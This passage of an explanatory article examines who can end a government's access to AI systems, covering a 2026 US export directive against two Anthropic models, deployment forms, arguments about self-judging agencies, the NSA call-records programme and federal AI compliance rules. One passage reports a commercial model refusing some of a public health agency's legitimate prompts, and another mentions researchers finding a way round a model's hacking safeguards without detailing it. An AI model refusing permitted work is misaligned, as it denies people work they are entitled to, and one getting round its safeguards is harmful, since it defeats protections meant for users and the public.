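# Who can end a government's access to an AI system

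## What government access to an AI system is, and how it can be ended

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for surveillance, policing, intelligence and war, and often get them from private companies. A government body has access to a system when it can use it in practice, whether or not its contract or the law allows it. To end that access, a supplier, a court, a regulator or another part of the state may withdraw permission, switch the system off, or do both. How much an outsider can do depends largely on where the system runs and who holds the files that make it work.

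### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, a US AI company, released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that work on computer defence. Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday, June 12 trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then turned to a legal order.

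Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 that afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department told the company to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. By about ten that evening, Fable's users had lost access. The department had not asked Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

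Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the legal basis as novel. The department required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. On June 26 it exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

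Governments were among those affected. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency, also lost Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them thought the agency might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements.

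One week before the directive, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it he told the military and the intelligence agencies to make sure that no company could disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend. The US government's directive then caused Anthropic to switch off everyone's access. Whether anyone could cut off a government's access in the same way depends first on the form that access takes.

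### Three forms of access

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into a useful output. A computer runs the model by doing arithmetic on the input with the weights. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files that can be moved or copied. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer.

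In a *supplier-run service*, the government never holds the model's weights. Its staff send requests over a network to computers run by the supplier or a cloud company, and get answers back. The supplier can close an account, block certain kinds of request, or withdraw the model. Requests can also be blocked without anyone deciding to restrict a particular customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The cloud company can also cut off access. On June 12 Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

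How precisely a supplier can cut off access depends on what it knows about its users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but two weeks later it could restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. A government agency is an organisation with a known account, so cutting off one agency should be technically easier than doing what the Commerce Department asked.

An *isolated deployment* is a model running on government or classified networks that the supplier can neither see nor reach. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best public description of one, based on undisputed facts in a lawsuit over Anthropic's contract terms. Since March 2025 the Department of War (the US government's current name for the Defense Department) has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for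 national security users, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy forbade some uses, but the court described it as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Government lawyers at first relied on the idea that Anthropic kept a back door into the deployed model, but later backed away from it.

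In such a deployment, the supplier can still stop sending new versions and withdraw its engineers, but the model will keep running, even as it falls behind its successors. The partner that operates the machines may be better able than the model's maker to stop it, depending on who staffs the site and who holds the administrator's credentials. The court's findings also concern only one company's product. A supplier and an agency could in principle agree to build a remote switch into an isolated deployment, although the June memorandum discourages US agencies from doing so.

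The remaining form of access is a *copy of the weights held by the state* as its own, which it can duplicate and move between machines as it likes. A government can get such a copy by training a model itself or by downloading one whose developer has published the weights. The memorandum provides for both routes, since it has agencies adapt open-source AI and allows them to develop systems internally where a commercial product will not do. No supplier can then switch the model off. Outsiders can still, for instance, refuse to sell the state more chips or cut the budget for the data centre, and a court or legislature can order officials to stop, but these measures are slow or depend on the holder obeying. Export controls do not help much either, because they can prevent a transfer but cannot delete a copy that a foreign government already holds. A US rule of January 2025 extended such controls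 to model weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Even a promise to delete the weights is hard to check, because an identical copy could be stored anywhere.

Taken literally, the June memorandum rules out an ordinary supplier-run service for any system on which the armed forces depend, because the supplier can always turn such a service off. Agencies may read the memorandum less strictly, since the president allowed them to proceed "through contractual clauses or other means", and a supplier could promise in a contract not to turn the service off while still being able to do so.

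### When permission ends and when the system stops

Revocation means ending or suspending access already granted. It can be legal, meaning the permission ends, or practical, meaning the system stops working. Either can happen without the other, though people often speak as if one led to the other. The Council on Foreign Relations, writing about the memorandum, similarly distinguished who controls a deployed system from what that system may lawfully do. It noted that the clause against disabling settles only who controls the system.

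American users of Fable 5 lost access in practice but not in law. The Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals, so US citizens had as much right to use the model on June 13 as on June 11, but it was no longer available. The NSA's analysts seem to have been in much the same position.

In an isolated deployment, an agency can also lose permission to use a model that still works. Suppose a supplier finds out that an agency has broken the terms and cancels the contract. The supplier can sue or complain in public, and the agency may well comply, but it is the agency that decides whether to stop using the model. Sometimes neither side wants both kinds of revocation at once. During its contract dispute, for example, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models for as long as the military needed to move to other products, and for as long as the government permitted it.

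*Refusal* differs from *revocation* in that it happens before access begins. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model, at the government's request, to a small group of government-approved partners. Customers outside that group had to wait, but they lost nothing they were already using. Revocation interrupts work in progress, so it meets more resistance.

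A *suspension* is a revocation after which access can be restored. The June directive turned out to be a suspension. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps would satisfy the officials. If a suspension has no stated condition for restoring access, the user will find it hard to tell from a permanent ban while it lasts, and perhaps the official who imposed it will too.

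*Non-renewal* happens when a contract expires and nobody signs another, so it requires no decision to stop. The Department of War's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, had a two-year term, and both sides could have let it lapse without anyone revoking anything. Lawmakers can deliberately create the same effect through expiry by default, a rule under which access ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Non-renewal is also primarily a legal event, and whether the system stops on the last day of the contract again depends on who is running it.

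### Five questions about any power to revoke

The law professor Oren Perez argues that a means of stopping AI is an institutional practice and not just a red button. In Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, that practice has four dimensions: what anyone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Where the user is a government, it also matters what happens when the person with the power stays silent, and whether the government can get round that person. This leads to five questions:

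- Who decides?
- What evidence do they see?
- Can they make the system stop?
- What happens if they do nothing?
- Can the beneficiary override or replace them?

The beneficiary is the government body, or the official above it, that gains from continued access. The revoker is whoever can end that access. In June the revoker was the Commerce Department. It was an outsider to the EU, but it answers to the same president as the NSA, and a president who wanted the NSA to have Mythos 5 could have told the department so.

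The department acted on a report that Amazon brought to it and on calls from at least five other companies. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It tested the reported technique and found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the finding seriously. This dispute concerned a public product that many people could examine, whereas in an isolated deployment the evidence consists of prompts and outputs on a classified network. A contract may name a trigger, meaning an event or finding that ends access or forces a decision on it, but the trigger is of little use if whoever can revoke access has no way to learn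 that it has occurred.

The Commerce Department had no technical means of its own to end access. It relied on a legal power that it had, or at least asserted, and on a company that complied within five hours after refusing an informal request earlier the same day. Perez's survey of AI incidents suggests that neither legal power nor technical means is enough alone. Two language models classified some 1,400 incidents of harm, of which Perez kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. These figures are a rough guide, because the incidents are not specifically about governments and the classification was automated.

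The June 12 letter changed what happened when a department did nothing. Both models had kept running by default, but after the letter they stayed off by default, and Anthropic had to get officials to make a decision. Most government access resembles the situation before the letter, in that it continues unless someone acts to end it.

An override is a beneficiary's power to keep or regain access despite a revocation. Fable's customers had none. One of them, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, asked a court to set the directive aside, and the rest waited. A government has more options. It may be able to change the law, dismiss the official who refused, or compel the supplier to continue, as the Secretary of War threatened to do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act at a meeting in February 2026. It can also buy from another supplier, and the secretary said at the same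 meeting that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Where that is true, a supplier that withdraws ends the government's access to one model, but the government may continue the use the supplier objected to with another.

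## Should the body that benefits be the only one able to end access?

If a government agency can override or replace anyone who tries to cut off its access to an AI system, the agency alone decides when that access ends. There are serious arguments both for leaving the decision with the agency and for giving someone else a share in it. The first argument for sharing it comes from the old legal rule that no one should be the judge in their own case.

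### Judging one's own cause

In the early seventeenth century, the College of Physicians in London had statutory power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's officers acted as "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. They brought the accusation, ruled on it and carried out the sentence, and the college kept part of the fines. The case became the leading common-law authority for the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause). The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule traces the maxim's history and argues against it in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012).

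The maxim that no one should judge their own case rests on accuracy and fairness. A judge with a stake in the outcome is more likely to get the answer wrong, and the losing side has no reason to accept the result even when the judge gets it right. Thomas Hobbes wrote that an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory has taken "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe".

James Madison extended the idea from courts to politics. In *Federalist* No. 10, an essay arguing for ratifying the US Constitution, he wrote that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thought this even truer of groups, such as a legislative majority voting on laws that favour it. His remedy, in No. 51, was to set officials with rival ambitions against one another. Madison did not expect officials to be free of interests, and an outside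 revoker can have interests too, as long as it gains nothing from continued use of the system.

An agency choosing whether to keep a surveillance system is not conducting a trial, so the maxim applies only by analogy. The US Supreme Court stretched it about as far in 1995, when it invoked the maxim in deciding whether judges could review the Attorney General's certification that a federal employee was acting within the scope of his job. The certification would have shielded the employee from a lawsuit. Vermeule finds this use of the maxim strained, because the Attorney General was at most favouring a colleague. An agency that rules on complaints about its own system is closer to Coke's physicians, since it is a party to the complaint and stands to gain from the ruling.

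### An illustrative calculation

An agency can make the wrong choice in good faith because it receives most of a system's benefits, such as faster analysis or more leads, while much of the harm falls on people outside it, including those it wrongly suspects. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose access is worth 10 units to the agency. In a harmful case, continued use does 40 units of harm to the public, but the agency feels only a fifth of that, or 8, through lawsuits, complaints and embarrassment. Its benefit exceeds the harm it feels, so it keeps using the system, at a net loss of 30 overall. In a benign case, the harm to the public is 2, so continued use produces a net gain of 8.

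In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 10 are harmful. If only the agency can end access, it continues in all 100. If an outside reviewer can also end access, the reviewer misses 30% of the harmful cases and wrongly stops 10% of the benign ones. The table compares each arrangement with perfect decisions, which would stop every harmful case and no benign ones.

| | Agency decides alone | Reviewer can end access |
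|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases that continue, at a loss of 30 each | 10 × 30 = 300 | 3 × 30 = 90 |
| Benign cases that stop, at a loss of 8 each | 0 | 9 × 8 = 72 |
| Total loss over 100 cases | 300 | 162 |
| Average loss per case | 3.0 | 1.62 |

This reviewer nearly halves the loss despite making many mistakes. Stopping seven harmful cases reduces the loss by 210, and each wrongful stop adds 8. The wrongful stops cancel out that reduction when there are about 26 of them among the 90 benign cases, a rate of roughly 29%. Above that rate, the public would be better off without the reviewer.

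The result depends heavily on how common harm is. If only one case in 100 is harmful, the reviewer is worth having only if its wrongful-stop rate is below about 2.7%. Even in the original example, access under the agency's sole control does more good than harm, because the 90 benign cases produce a gain of 720 and the harmful ones a loss of 300. The agency in the example would also stop the harmful cases itself, with no outside revoker, if it bore more than a quarter of the harm to the public (10 out of 40).

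### Evidence and dependence

How often a reviewer errs depends on the evidence it sees, and the agency usually holds that evidence. For example, in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that a secret court order required Verizon, a phone company, to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, including numbers, times and durations. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, defended the agency's bulk programmes by citing 54 cases in which they had contributed to understanding or disrupting terrorist plots. By December he cited only eight events in which the phone records had played a role. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that within the United States the phone records had identified a previously unknown terrorist suspect only once. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining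 the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) presents these figures together.

The figures measure different things. Alexander's 54 covered several programmes, and the Board's single case leaves out lesser uses that Landau and Lubin accept were real, such as corroborating other evidence, ranking urgent leads and ruling people out. Still, someone deciding in summer 2013 whether to continue the phone programme would have had a very different impression of it from someone who read the Board's report. The agency's account of its own compliance could also be wrong, as the court that supervised the programme had found in 2009. An agency running an AI model in an isolated deployment would have the same control over the evidence.

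A government that uses AI also tends to find it harder to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they could not function without them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse an order. AI could do much of this work. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt it because rival states will, because it costs less than officials do, and because software does not build a power base of its own. They suggest that oversight boards might formally survive but lose any real control over the systems that carry out policy. Other writers worry that citizens could lose power faster, if a few officials use AI to stage a coup.

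Kulveit and colleagues also describe how firms that expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes the automation harder to avoid. A government agency could become dependent in the same way if it let its analysts retire and trained no successors. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how much any agency depends on AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and it makes an outside power to revoke access less useful over time. In the illustrative example, suppose dependence doubles the value of access from 10 to 20 because the agency can no longer do the work any other way. The agency would then have to feel half the public cost before it stopped by itself. The highest wrongful-stop rate at which a reviewer is still worth having would fall from 29% to under 9%, so the reviewer in the table would do slightly more harm than good. An outside power to end access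 is therefore easier to justify and to use if it exists before the agency reorganises its work around the system.

### Reasons to leave the decision with the agency

Vermeule calls the maxim a half-truth. American legislators set their own pay and often draw their own electoral districts. Judges rule on the limits of judicial power and decide cases about their own salaries. Regulators investigate a company, bring the charges and then decide them. Vermeule thinks there are often good reasons for these arrangements.

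Somebody has to have the last word on ending access. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), critics feared that if the US Supreme Court could overturn state courts on questions of federal law, federal judges would be defining their own power. Justice Joseph Story replied that the final decision "must rest somewhere". If state courts had kept that decision, they would have been defining their own power instead. A regulator with the final say over an agency's AI system would likewise decide how far its own authority extends.

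An independent body may also lose its independence. Arizona gave an independent commission the job of drawing electoral districts, but in 2011 the governor and the state senate removed its chair, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Vermeule also cites evidence that presidents typically control policy at nominally independent agencies by the end of their first term, partly through appointments. A government that appoints the revoker may end up with one who shares its wishes. These examples are a reason to examine how revokers are appointed and removed, but they do not show whether a partly independent revoker is better than none.

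Expertise is a more practical reason. The people with the largest stake in a decision have the most incentive to learn about it, so a more impartial decision-maker is often less informed. Medieval English juries came from the neighbourhood because neighbours knew the facts, whereas modern courts exclude jurors who already know about the case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that could investigate doctors, bring charges and rule on them, which is close to the arrangement Coke condemned. The Court thought that banning this combination would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

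An outsider reviewing a military or intelligence system would be at a particular disadvantage. The reviewer might see an alarming output without knowing that analysts had discarded it, or order a halt without knowing what else relied on the system. The agency may be unable to explain without revealing a source. A reviewer who knows only what is public could easily exceed the 29% rate in the example. Security clearances and technical staff would help, but reviewers would still get most of their information from the agency and might come to share its views.

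Vermeule's argument about autonomy applies most directly to suppliers. At the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, delegates worried about letting members of Congress set their own pay, but worried more about letting the states pay them. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", Alexander Hamilton told them. Whoever can switch off a defence ministry's systems might similarly use that power to influence decisions unrelated to the original complaint. The June memorandum's instruction that no company should be able to disable a mission system guards against this.

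Democratic accountability adds to the objection. Voters choose the people who direct the armed forces and can remove them. A company that withdrew a system the day before an attack would answer to its shareholders and customers, and voters could not remove its directors. On this view, a country that wants to limit what its army does with AI should pass a law. The argument is strong against private companies, weaker against judges and regulators who act under a statute, and barely applies to an elected legislature. It also depends on voters knowing what the government is doing. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in 2001, but the government did not publicly acknowledge the programme until after Snowden's disclosures in 2013, by which time three presidential elections had passed.

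The most alarming possibility is that a system stops working in the middle of an operation. Hamilton made a related point when he defended the president's power to pardon rebels without waiting for Congress: "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." He was writing about delay in reaching a decision, so his point also counts against a slow revoker who lets harm continue. But a sudden stop can do damage that the illustrative example leaves out, since a stop there loses only the benefit of access. The reviewer in the table makes 16 stops in 100 cases, seven right and nine wrong, and improves on the agency by 138 in total. If the disruption from each stop did 8.6 in harm, almost as much as access is worth, the improvement would vanish. In a live military operation, the harm could be far greater.

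This is a strong reason to control how access ends. Whoever revokes access could forbid new uses while letting current operations finish, or give the agency enough notice to switch to something else, as Anthropic offered to do during its contract dispute with the US military. Any harm would continue during the notice period, so giving notice would make little sense where the operation under way is itself the abuse.

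Vermeule asks people who design institutions to compare the biases and drawbacks of each arrangement, and admits that they will be guessing how much weight to give each factor. He does not conclude that bodies should generally judge themselves. He also notes that self-dealing can be limited without moving the decision elsewhere. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. The president can pardon traitors, but a president who took part in the treason could still be impeached. Similarly, a state could leave the decision about an AI system with the agency but require a more senior official's approval, or it could publish how often the agency uses the system. These measures make the agency take more account of the burden on the public.

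They depend, however, on someone outside being able to see and respond. Several delegates in 1787 thought letting legislators set their own pay carried little risk, and Vermeule suggests this was perhaps because the public can so easily see that pay. Citizens cannot watch a classified system in the same way. When use is secret, the case for an outsider with access to the evidence is stronger than Vermeule's examples would suggest, even if that outsider should have only limited power to stop the use.

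### The NSA's call-records programme, 2015–2020

The later history of the NSA's phone-records programme is a counterexample to the stronger claim, sometimes made by critics of the security services, that an agency never gives up a capability once it has it. If that claim were true, pressure on the agency could never substitute for an outside body able to revoke its access.

In 2015 Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance, to obtain those connected with a suspect. An order covered "two hops", meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts, so a few orders could produce a very large number of records. With 40 orders each year, the NSA collected 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, according to Landau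 (2020) in *It's Never Too Late to Think about NSA's CDR Collection Program*.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had found "technical irregularities" in the records the companies supplied and was deleting all three years of records collected under the programme. The following March, *The Washington Post* reported that collection had stopped by September 2018. By April 2019, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the NSA had recommended ending the programme, no court or legislature had ordered it to stop.

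The programme had produced very little. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and had contributed to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of these, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

Landau and Lubin attribute the low yield mainly to changes outside the NSA. Terrorists had moved from ordinary calls and texts to internet applications, and the centrally run plots of 2001 had given way to looser recruitment by groups such as Islamic State. Section 702, a separate legal power that let the agency target the internet communications of foreigners abroad, had become far more useful. Landau and Lubin think the phone records had already lost their value when Congress passed the 2015 law. If so, the NSA spent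 about three years collecting records it did not need before it stopped.

Two Board members said one could also argue that the 2015 law itself had made the records "less operationally valuable" while adding to the privacy problem it was meant to reduce. They acknowledged not knowing how much of the decline was due to technology. If they were right, Congress unintentionally helped end the programme by making it less worthwhile for the agency to continue.

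Restraint would mean giving up something useful because it harms other people. The NSA showed some sign of this when it destroyed three years of records that it could have gone on searching, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, listed "compliance and data integrity concerns" among the reasons for the suspension. He also listed the programme's costs and its relative intelligence value, and judging by the Board's figures, those two reasons would probably have been enough. In the terms of the illustrative example, the benefit to the agency had fallen below the share of the burden that the agency itself bore, at which point even a wholly self-interested agency would stop. Part of that burden came from rules imposed by outsiders. The episode therefore disproves the claim that agencies never give anything up, but it is little evidence of what an agency would do with a system that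 harmed others and was still valuable to the agency.

The NSA had stopped using the capability, but the officials above it wanted to be able to restore it whenever they chose. In an August 2019 letter quoted in The Hill's *Trump administration urges Congress to reauthorize NSA surveillance program*, Coats asked Congress to make the legal power for the programme permanent, because technology and adversaries' habits might change. His acting successor repeated the request a month later, in a statement that Jaffer cited in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Congress extended the law only to March 15, 2020, and it then lapsed. A bipartisan attempt to revise it collapsed that May, after President Trump opposed it and Republican support fell away.

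## US federal agencies that decide for themselves

The NSA stopped its phone-records programme without an order from outside. The White House now relies on similar self-restraint for most AI in the civilian government. Each agency checks its own riskiest systems and is supposed to stop using any that fall short. These rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies' management.

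### How M-25-21 works

The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, so an agency starts by deciding whether a use qualifies. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including police facial recognition, crime forecasting, risk scores for immigrants and decisions about welfare benefits. An agency official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

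For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it tests the system and assesses its likely benefits, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Afterwards, it monitors the system for harm, trains the people who operate it, maintains suitable human oversight, offers those affected a human review or appeal where appropriate, and collects feedback from users and the public. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, but the official who accepts the risk can sign despite the reviewer's concerns.

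Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place and document them. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The agency itself judges whether the system complies, and a non-compliant system keeps running until the agency turns it off. The rule resembles expiry by default only in that permission to use a non-compliant system ended on a fixed date.

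An agency can also keep using a non-compliant system if its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find in writing that following the rule would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer does not need OMB's approval, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them.

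The chief AI officer comes closest to having the power to end an agency's use of an AI system, and can withdraw a waiver or reclassify a use as high-impact at any time. But OMB also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, published shortly before M-25-21, found that 89% of the publicly named officers already had another main job, such as chief information officer. An officer may therefore have to decide whether to stop a system they bought in their other job. People harmed by a system cannot use M-25-21 to force a decision, because it gives the public no rights.

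### AI in national security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Under federal law, these include systems that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, military command or weapons, and systems that handle classified information. The exclusion applies by system rather than by agency, so a classified network at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) falls outside the memorandum, while software that handles soldiers' pay may fall within it. Intelligence agencies' ordinary systems are also exempt from the high-impact rules, and the Defense Department does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. Even self-policing under the memorandum therefore does not extend to the uses with perhaps the most at stake, such as Claude Gov on classified networks.

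For these systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the intelligence director's ethics principles. The directive, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

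In October 2024 President Biden issued what MeriTalk called the first national security memorandum on AI. A framework released with it banned some uses and required safeguards for others, though a department's chief AI officer could waive those safeguards. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, by contrast, guards against suppliers cutting off access. These are all executive policies, so a president can change them without Congress's approval. Under them, officials who answer to the president decide whether to stop using an AI system.

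### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Neither OMB nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, appears to have published counts of the systems that agencies stopped because of the deadline, the waivers they granted, or any extensions. M-25-21 has no procedure for granting extensions. Under the 2024 memorandum it replaced, agencies that needed more time had to ask OMB, Biometric Update reported.

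The fullest public account is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the agencies' inventories, the lists of AI uses they must publish every year.

| Agency | What it did by the deadline or soon after |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued uses that fell short |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
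| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
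| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Gave no reply and published no updated inventory |

Some systems did stop, and the deadline gave agencies a reason to review their lists. The only waiver in use that FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Having so few waivers does not necessarily mean that nearly every agency complied, because an agency that reclassifies a use as not high-impact no longer has to follow the minimum practices or get a waiver.

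Agencies have fairly often decided that AI uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories. It also found 32 that agencies had listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and then downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies placed 110 uses in a category for those presumed high-impact but "determined not to be".

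Some of these judgments are surely right, since a tool that only searches a database may not decide anything. But AI often informs a person who makes the final decision, and an agency can nearly always describe that person's judgment as the principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants was probably not high-impact. But pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

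Even when an agency labels a use high-impact, there is little evidence that it complies. Brookings found that agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses, though many agencies had filed their inventories months before the deadline. About 9% of all the uses in the inventories were retired, but agencies retire software for many reasons, so the figure does not measure enforcement. A completed form may also describe safeguards that an agency can no longer staff. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

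### Homeland Security after the deadline

DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. In January, its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency was still working on the impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, an app agents were already using to identify people by their faces. In April, nobody outside the government could tell whether the app, or dozens of other high-impact uses at DHS, had met the requirements or should have stopped.

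The July inventory did record that some uses had ended. ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. If she was right, ICE, like the NSA, gave up something that was of little value to it.

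ICE took a different approach to a tool for tracking licence plates, which it had listed as operational since September 2025. In July it moved the tool back to "pilot", a status that would exempt it from the minimum practices, and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards. It gave no reason. Moves to stricter categories were rarer, though the Transportation Security Administration did upgrade one screening tool to high-impact.

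In September 2026 a new DHS directive gave the department's chief AI officer the much wider power to waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that a rule is not a rule if it includes a way to turn it off. He objected that the officer needs no independent review, does not have to notify Congress or the public, and can grant a waiver with no end date.

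A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use one to avoid M-25-21's conditions. But the surveillance ban is the department's own rule, and where no law or OMB policy also forbids the surveillance, the department alone decides whether to keep the ban. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

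### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

GAO also audits agencies from outside the executive branch, but it can only recommend changes. In 2023 it made 35 recommendations about federal AI to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OMB officials declined to meet GAO's staff for that report.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and have a legal right to see their records. They report to both the agency's head and Congress, but they too can only recommend. In early 2025, the DHS inspector general urged the department to track its privacy reviews of AI more carefully. An inspector general could discover that a system breaks the rules even when the public cannot see it, and give a revoker the evidence to act on.

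On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

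The president also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January. The Board could not order an agency to stop a programme, but it could check an agency's claims, as it had with the NSA's phone records. The removals left it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the removed members sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. The law creating the Board does not say when a president may remove a member, but Walton reasoned that members the president could dismiss at will could not provide the independent oversight Congress wanted. An appeals court put his ruling on hold in July.

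### Trump v. Slaughter

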